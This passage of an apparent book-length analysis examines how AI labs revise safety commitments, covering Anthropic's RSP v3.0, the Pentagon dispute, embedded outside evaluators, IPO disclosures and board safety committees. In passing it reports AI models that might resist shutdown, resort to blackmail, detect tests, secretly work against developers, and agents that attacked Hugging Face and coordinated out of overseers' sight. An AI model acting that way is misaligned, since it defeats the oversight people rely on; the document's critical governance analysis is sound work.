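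OpenAI's board could have told employees more about its charge against Altman. In his memo about the dismissal over the Acuña plant, Paul O'Neill showed Alcoa's employees which conduct he would not accept, even if they thought the penalty too harsh. OpenAI's directors may have had legal reasons to say less, or wanted to protect colleagues who had confided in them. Even so, one example of inaccurate information about a safety process, with the names removed, would have let employees compare the charge with what they knew of that process and given Altman a specific claim to answer.

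## When AI labs reverse a safety position

When a lab drops a safety commitment, its staff often can't tell whether it is breaking its word or correcting a mistake. Leaders usually offer a respectable reason either way. One way to judge that reason is to ask what else the leaders would do if they believed it.

### Five reasons and how to test them

Leaders often justify a reversal by saying that rivals would go ahead anyway. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on every developer, so a careful lab that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. For example, if the careful lab's next model carries a 1 percent risk of disaster and its rival's carries 3 percent, the total risk is about 4 percent. If the careful lab stops and the rival becomes more reckless, the rival's risk alone could rise to 5 percent, which is worse than if both had continued. If it rises only to 3.5 percent, stopping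 is safer. Leaders who use this argument should explain which outcome they expect. They should also keep every safeguard that would not put them far behind, and promise to restore the others once rivals accept the same rule.

A lab may also reverse a rule because it was badly designed. People who wrote safety policies in 2023 were guessing about systems that did not exist yet. This explanation is more believable if leaders described the flaw well before the rule could stop something they wanted to do, and if the replacement serves the same purpose. Some design errors would be expected to make rules too lenient, so a lab whose corrections always loosen its rules is probably doing something other than fixing errors.

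A lab should drop a precaution if the danger it guards against turns out not to exist. But leaders might say that the facts have changed when the danger is the same and the precaution has only become more burdensome. A greater burden may also justify a revision, provided leaders admit that this is the reason. Leaders are more convincing if they said beforehand what evidence would change their minds, and if they have also tightened rules after bad news.

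Another argument is that a lab needs to stay at the frontier to have influence. Only labs with leading models can study the newest dangers at first hand, and other companies copy those labs. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. However, this argument can excuse almost anything that keeps a lab in front. Leaders who believe it should be able to name something they would refuse to do even if refusing meant losing their lead.

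Some leaders say governments should decide which safety rules labs follow. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and only governments can bind every lab at once. A leader who means this will support specific laws that would cost the company money, and will listen to officials who ask for more caution as well as those who ask for less. The argument is a poor reason to drop a voluntary rule before a law has replaced it.

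### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, has no such requirement. Williams and Freund compare the two texts.

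| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can do AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold (two years of progress in one), with no promise of a safety case |
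| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons (ASL-3) | In force | Still in force, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The company had found the policy's capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one lab might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

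Anthropic's main argument was that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger huge costs or a pause.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was binding.

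Anthropic passes some of the tests for the argument about rivals. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. It also changed the policy before its models had reached the highest levels. It still paused some training in August, after its models had broken into real systems, so dropping the pledge did not rule out pausing.

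It does less well on others. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short of what that argument requires. They also list promises it could easily have made regardless of what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability level.

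The change to the threshold for AI research deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic raised it while its models were improving quickly at that kind of work, and gave up the promise of a safety case at the lower level. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the sample size and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence about overall risk. Anthropic therefore loosened a rule in an area where its own evidence of safety was poor, although METR's review doesn't show that the models were dangerous.

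Critics disagree about how much the loss of the pledge matters. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative, because an actual pause would have warned the world more credibly than a report that admits high risk while defending a release. They became more positive after studying the new reports and goals, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But he thinks the company showed more integrity by breaking its commitments officially than it would have by breaking them silently later.

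Anthropic had been less open about an earlier change. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the detailed ASL-4 warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. A marked-up PDF linked from the company's page of policy changes showed that the promise had been dropped, but the main list on that page did not, so an employee who relied on the list would not have known.

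### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week that it released version 3.0, Anthropic kept another commitment despite serious consequences. It wanted a Pentagon contract to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for guiding autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed. On Friday, February 27, President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to SFist's *Sam Altman Admits Friday Pentagon Deal Was Rushed* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

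Anthropic refused only some military work. Goldman cites a *Washington Post* report that US forces used a targeting system containing Claude during operations in Iran.

One argument for the government is that elected officials, unlike a supplier's executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Another is that commanders can't base plans on software whose maker might object to a mission. The argument for Anthropic is that companies are normally free to turn down a sale, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, as it did the same day. Declaring Anthropic a risk went well beyond choosing another supplier.

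OpenAI had once restricted military work more tightly than Anthropic was now trying to. Its policies explicitly banned military and warfare uses until 2024, when it removed the bans, which Goldman links to competitive pressure. By 2026 it was relying on limits written into a contract. On the Monday after the deal, Altman announced added terms saying the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The terms also covered deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, but they may not cover surveillance that officials describe as accidental.

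Altman conceded that he had rushed the deal and it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI had been trying to de-escalate the conflict. He also said he had urged the Pentagon not to punish Anthropic and hoped it would offer Anthropic the same terms. In a leaked memo to his staff, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". SFist wrote that OpenAI had apparently won the safeguards Anthropic had asked for. Amodei had an obvious interest in disputing this, as Altman did in presenting the terms as strong.

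The refusal may also have brought Anthropic customers. That weekend, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores. Goldman reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen 36 percent in two weeks to more than $19 billion, though she attributed the growth partly to demand for its coding models. Anthropic's leaders could hardly have counted on these gains when they refused, so the refusal is still good evidence of what they were willing to risk.

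The Pentagon was clearly going to get AI from someone, so Anthropic could have used the argument it had made on Tuesday to justify giving in. It held out anyway, and the rival that took the contract then strengthened its limits on surveillance. Anthropic's stand may have contributed to that. If so, one company's restraint can achieve something even when a competitor is ready to step in. But pausing the training of new models would hurt a lab far more than losing one customer.

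### OpenAI on regulation

OpenAI's emphasis on regulation has shifted more than once. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he first testified in 2023 (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI later submitted written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, when ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, that stressed the need for American AI to prevail over an authoritarian version. In September 2026, Altman welcomed a federal framework with uniform safety requirements for the most advanced models and said that competitive pressure in America could not justify recklessness, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*.

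Altman blames Congress for the lack of a law. He thinks it has struggled to keep up with the technology and to regulate it without slowing innovation. Critics say regulation could help OpenAI and Anthropic by making it harder for smaller companies to compete, though rules that apply only to the most advanced models would mostly avoid this problem. But a uniform federal rule might replace stricter state laws, so Altman's general support commits OpenAI to little until he backs a particular bill.

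### The promise of embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access its employees have. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Within a week, a letter backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

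Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require METR to redact narrow categories of information but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

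Anthropic compared this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16. thezvi and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the terms.

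| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with models, periods and questions agreed in advance |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal, with a second assessment still under discussion |
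| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI said the assessors would see some of the same material as its researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, called this "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A spokesperson said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

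Critics compared the access allowed under the agreements with what an employee has every day. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo can interview only the employees OpenAI approves. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with bad news about a manager may not want the company to know about the meeting.

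What Apollo may publish is also disputed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a company with so much control over an investigation cannot call it independent. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.

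The two sides disagree partly because "employee-like access" can mean either seeing the same sensitive material as an employee or having an employee's freedom to look around, ask colleagues and follow up something unexpected. OpenAI partly provides the first but mostly not the second. Altman's wording suggests he meant the broader kind, and Anthropic's agreement a month earlier had shown that a lab could offer something close to it, which weakens OpenAI's point about the lack of standards.

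The new terms improve on OpenAI's past practice. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Under the new terms, Apollo has the right to publish unfavorable findings and to explain how redactions affect them. OpenAI can fairly claim progress, but its critics can still fairly say that it has not kept Altman's promise.

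OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the accord, which companies signed on September 29, calls for an "independent external auditor" to assess their internal controls. Altman's September pledge was a different promise, and thezvi took OpenAI's failure to mention it as a sign that the company was retreating. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak has reason to be angry with OpenAI, but readers can compare the pledge with the agreements themselves.

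OpenAI could still use the pilots as a first step. It and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, covering how test results affect decisions to release models. If that assessment goes ahead with broader access, the November terms will look more like a cautious start.

### When a revision is sound

A lab shouldn't keep every commitment forever. When leaders don't intend to obey a rule, staff are tempted to distort their measurements of danger, as Silicon Valley Bank's risk department did with its stress test. Revising the rule openly at least removes that temptation.

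A revision is easier to trust when the lab announces it in advance. Suppose a lab expects a model to cross a danger threshold in April and relaxes the threshold in March, with immediate effect. Staff will reasonably suspect that the launch drove the change. If revisions took effect only after 90 days, or never applied to models already in training, the old rule would still cover the April model and leaders would gain nothing by rushing the change. Anthropic announced and released version 3.0 of its safety policy on the same day, so the public had no advance notice.

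Leaders should also publish the old and new texts together, explain each change, and say what would make them restore the old rule. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in unusual detail, although Williams and Freund note that it gave no reason for removing radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. OpenAI could have published Altman's pledge alongside the November terms and explained the differences. Security might justify some of them, such as keeping assessors out of Slack channels that contain customers' data, but the explanation would still show staff that their leaders remembered the promise.

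Outside review is the hardest procedure to fake. Under version 3.0, a third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments, but the policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, so some of the people best able to spot a weak argument can read it in full. Employees can report violations anonymously.

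Before a proposed revision takes effect, a reviewer could also judge whether it lowers protection and whether the evidence supports the stated reason. METR's agreement with Anthropic would let METR publish such a judgment, because the agreement covers the company's safety practices as well as its models. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

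## Chief executives' essays and memos

In an essay of nearly 4,000 words, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators. This was the only step in the essay's plan that Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did. Much of what chief executives write, like the rest of that essay, describes dangers, benefits and what other people ought to do. Their staff have to work out whether any of it will change their work.

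### What a statement can do

A chief executive's essay reaches staff directly, as a staff-wide message does. It can also make it harder for executives to break the promises they make in it, because critics will criticize them if they do, as Korbak criticized Altman over his pledge on evaluators.

Amodei thinks a lab's public positions strongly influence recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes this mechanism, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is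 proud of. Rivals may therefore get an exaggerated idea of what recruits care about.

Governments are harder to persuade. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Seventeen days after the essay, though, major labs signed the White House Accord, which Amodei says recommended similar steps. His essay may have contributed, but the Hugging Face breach had already put the White House under pressure to act.

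Investors were also reading Amodei's essay, which called for a slower industry while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). Alberto reports that some readers took the essay for marketing. Outsiders can't determine Amodei's motives, but they can ask what consequences he would face if he didn't mean what he wrote.

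### When to believe a statement

A promise is a costly signal if it costs a careless leader more than a careful one. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $10 million a year to a lab because it makes hiring easier. Writing that safety comes first costs nothing, so careful and careless leaders both write it, and readers can't tell them apart. Now suppose a lab promises to let outside evaluators publish what they find. Hosting the evaluators costs any lab $4 million, but a careless lab also expects to lose $20 million when they publish, so only a careful lab gains from making the promise.

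A chief executive's public promise sets an example only if it is specific enough for people to tell when the lab has broken it, and if someone who doesn't report to the chief executive can check. The lab must also lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. The chief executive should repeat the promise inside the company, because an engineer who reads about caution in a public essay and about beating a rival in the weekly staff message will believe the staff message.

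### Amodei's essays, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described a world in which people had dealt with the risks of AI and were using it to advance medicine, economic development and peace. Amodei later wrote that he had wanted to "give people something inspiring to fight for". Staff cannot check their employer's conduct against a vision of this kind.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published on January 26, reversed Amodei's earlier emphasis. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the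 remedies included giving models a written set of values, monitoring them constantly and passing laws that require labs to be open about their practices. Anthropic already trained its models on such values and already favored such laws, so these recommendations would require little change from the company. Quartz described the essay as a positioning statement as well as a warning.

Four weeks later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training and refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week. Its staff probably learned more about its priorities from those two decisions than from the essay.

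The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more direct about speed. Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

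Amodei also explained why he had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". But he also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he did not say how much of its advantage Anthropic would give up alone. The essay therefore puts safety ahead of speed most clearly in the case where rivals also slow down. The exception is the pledge on evaluators, which makes his other promises more believable because evaluators inside the company can check whether Anthropic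 keeps them.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) noted that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay. Two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November. These releases don't contradict the essay, which says that pacing does not mean halting progress. But if a call for slower progress fits any release schedule, nobody can show that its author has broken it.

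Measurements of Anthropic's work are more informative than its release dates. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that in November METR concluded the company's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, mostly because its researchers were using AI tools. The finding suggests that the slowdown had not yet begun, but it doesn't show that Amodei ignored his own advice, because much of the acceleration may have come before the essay.

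Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI risks. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. An employee who had read "a substantial fraction" might have expected a higher figure. The share of staff time spent on safety could be much higher, though, because some safety work, such as writing policy or interviewing testers, needs little computing power.

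### The November delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the sequel, which contained more commitments than the first essay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if safety and security are still inadequate in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

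In October, thezvi had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not limit the pace of its frontier development on its own, apart from admitting evaluators. The delay is evidence against that reading. The delay is specific, and METR's staff inside the company could probably check it, though outsiders can't see when a training run begins. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model could cost the company a lot of sales.

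However, Anthropic had released two models that same month, so waiting may have set the company back less than at other times. Small-scale research also continued. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at twice the old rate, the company would be back on its old trend after another six weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent that Monday, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Investors may have been reacting less to the delay than to Amodei's statement in the essay that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Anthropic's share price is therefore a poor measure of what the delay cost.

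The essay also makes a new commitment that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers per hour. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, and now puts the figure at 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

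Amodei could answer that a single lab can't wait as long as a law could make every lab wait. That is a fair reason for Anthropic not to wait 90 days, but it doesn't explain why the company can't wait more than 14.

In the sequel, Amodei promises that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." He doesn't say what evidence would convince him, so his staff can't tell how close the company is to stopping. Representative Greg Casar objects to the whole approach. He wrote in reply to Amodei that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and he wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

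### Replies from other labs

Altman endorsed the September essay and said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, OpenAI's staff were hearing about it at work as well as on X, which is some evidence that he was sincere. He also matched the pledge on evaluators, though OpenAI later agreed to narrower access. At a conference the week Anthropic's shares began trading, he called the rivalry between labs a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that more caution was warranted. He is right that no single company created the race, but his description leaves out his own decisions about speed.

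OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been blunter a few days before Amodei's essay. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Pachocki gave no date, but the company paused training of its latest models later that month, which was consistent with his warning.

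Elon Musk also endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse of a model, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support too, but Alberto reports a matching commitment only from Altman.

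Such statements can also be compared with a company's lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said tech companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may prefer a single federal rule, but a company that invites evaluators voluntarily and opposes a law requiring them remains free to dismiss them.

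### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus differs from an essay because investors can sue if it misstates or leaves out something important. The State of AI, an industry website, argues that talking about existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic, and was even useful as branding, until the company had to describe the risk in a document for which it could be held legally liable.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also covers many of the subjects in Amodei's public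 statements.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "We must slow the pace" | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (September draft) |
| Safe release | The company will take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" | "No assurance" that its safeguards "will prove adequate" |
| Cost of safety | "At many points we have given up revenue" | Safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" |
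| Benefit to humanity | AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" |

The law encourages the pessimism that makes the right-hand column sound more candid. A company is harder to sue over a danger it has already disclosed, so its lawyers have good reason to list too many. Before the filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor offering "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilization. The real filing came close to this. Given the legal incentive, its 93 pages are weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders worry more than SpaceX's do.

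Legal liability also protects investors, though other people are more exposed to a catastrophe. Anthropic often describes dangers by their effect on the company, such as "reputational harm". Thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down.

The more useful passages describe how the company makes money. Anthropic told investors in the September draft that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It also acknowledged that models may recognize when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Employees can infer from these statements that the company has a strong reason to release models often and an imperfect way of knowing whether they are safe. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that its governance may lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to The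 Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This disclosure gives the company some room to act on its essays, because investors who lose money from a safety delay will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

On the day of the listing, November 19, Amodei said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". A safety delay that lowered the stock price would now cost more people money, including the employees who carry it out. NPR estimated employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, and each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a higher share price. They still have reason to want one, because each would keep more than $4 billion and may also want the charities to receive more.

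### Safety frameworks

It should be easier to hold a lab to its safety framework than to its chief executive's essay, because the framework exists to state what the lab will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from the risk management system of Campos and colleagues, who think the tone set at the top is the main influence on risk culture.

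Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. On governance, which includes risk culture, the median was 20 percent, and a company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk.

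Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so leaders could decide against those steps without breaking a commitment. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

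The scores measure what companies wrote, and a lab may be more careful or careless in practice than its documents suggest. Campos also helped write the study, so the same people set the standard and applied it. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its 34 percent score is for a policy no longer in effect.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), or about $1 million every 16 minutes. The fine also gives labs a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

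## Chief executives on their own safety committees

Small fines are unlikely to restrain a lab, so it matters more whether anyone inside the company can overrule the chief executive. The board of directors can, and at OpenAI and Anthropic it has assigned safety to a committee of a few directors. Such a committee can do little unless it can see test results before a launch, question the people who ran the tests, and delay the release. In the earlier example of a rushed hacking test, a committee that questioned the engineer might have learned about the spoiled runs, which the chief executive did not know about.

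Labs also have internal committees of managers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council that its chief operating officer co-chaired. Executives belong on these committees because the committees help them make decisions. A board committee is meant to check those decisions, so a chief executive who joins one is reviewing their own work.

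### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than ten days after it dissolved the Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). The committee was to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Its nine members were Altman, three other directors and five employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman and his employees held six seats, and critics objected that every member was an insider.

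In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board, without chief executive Sam Altman or the employees who had been members. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI wrote that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, on which Altman still sat, the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

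The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee central to the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission and not stockholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the foundation's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter sits only on that board but may observe all meetings of the corporation's board. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

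Kolter would not say at the time whether the committee had ever delayed a release. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He also said nobody had pushed back. His testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring.

This is good evidence that the committee has used its power, though outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so many of OpenAI's staff may not know either, and may have learned little from the delays about their leaders' priorities.

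Managers can also hold back a model themselves. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That decision can't be counted as a third use of the committee's power without evidence that the committee took part.

### What the committee may not know

Altman's departure made the committee more independent of him, but it still depends on his managers for information. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier incidents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board in early July, so they could not have told the committee about it.

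The committee could look for such problems itself if it had investigators. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The corporation must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The contract for this support is not public, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see.

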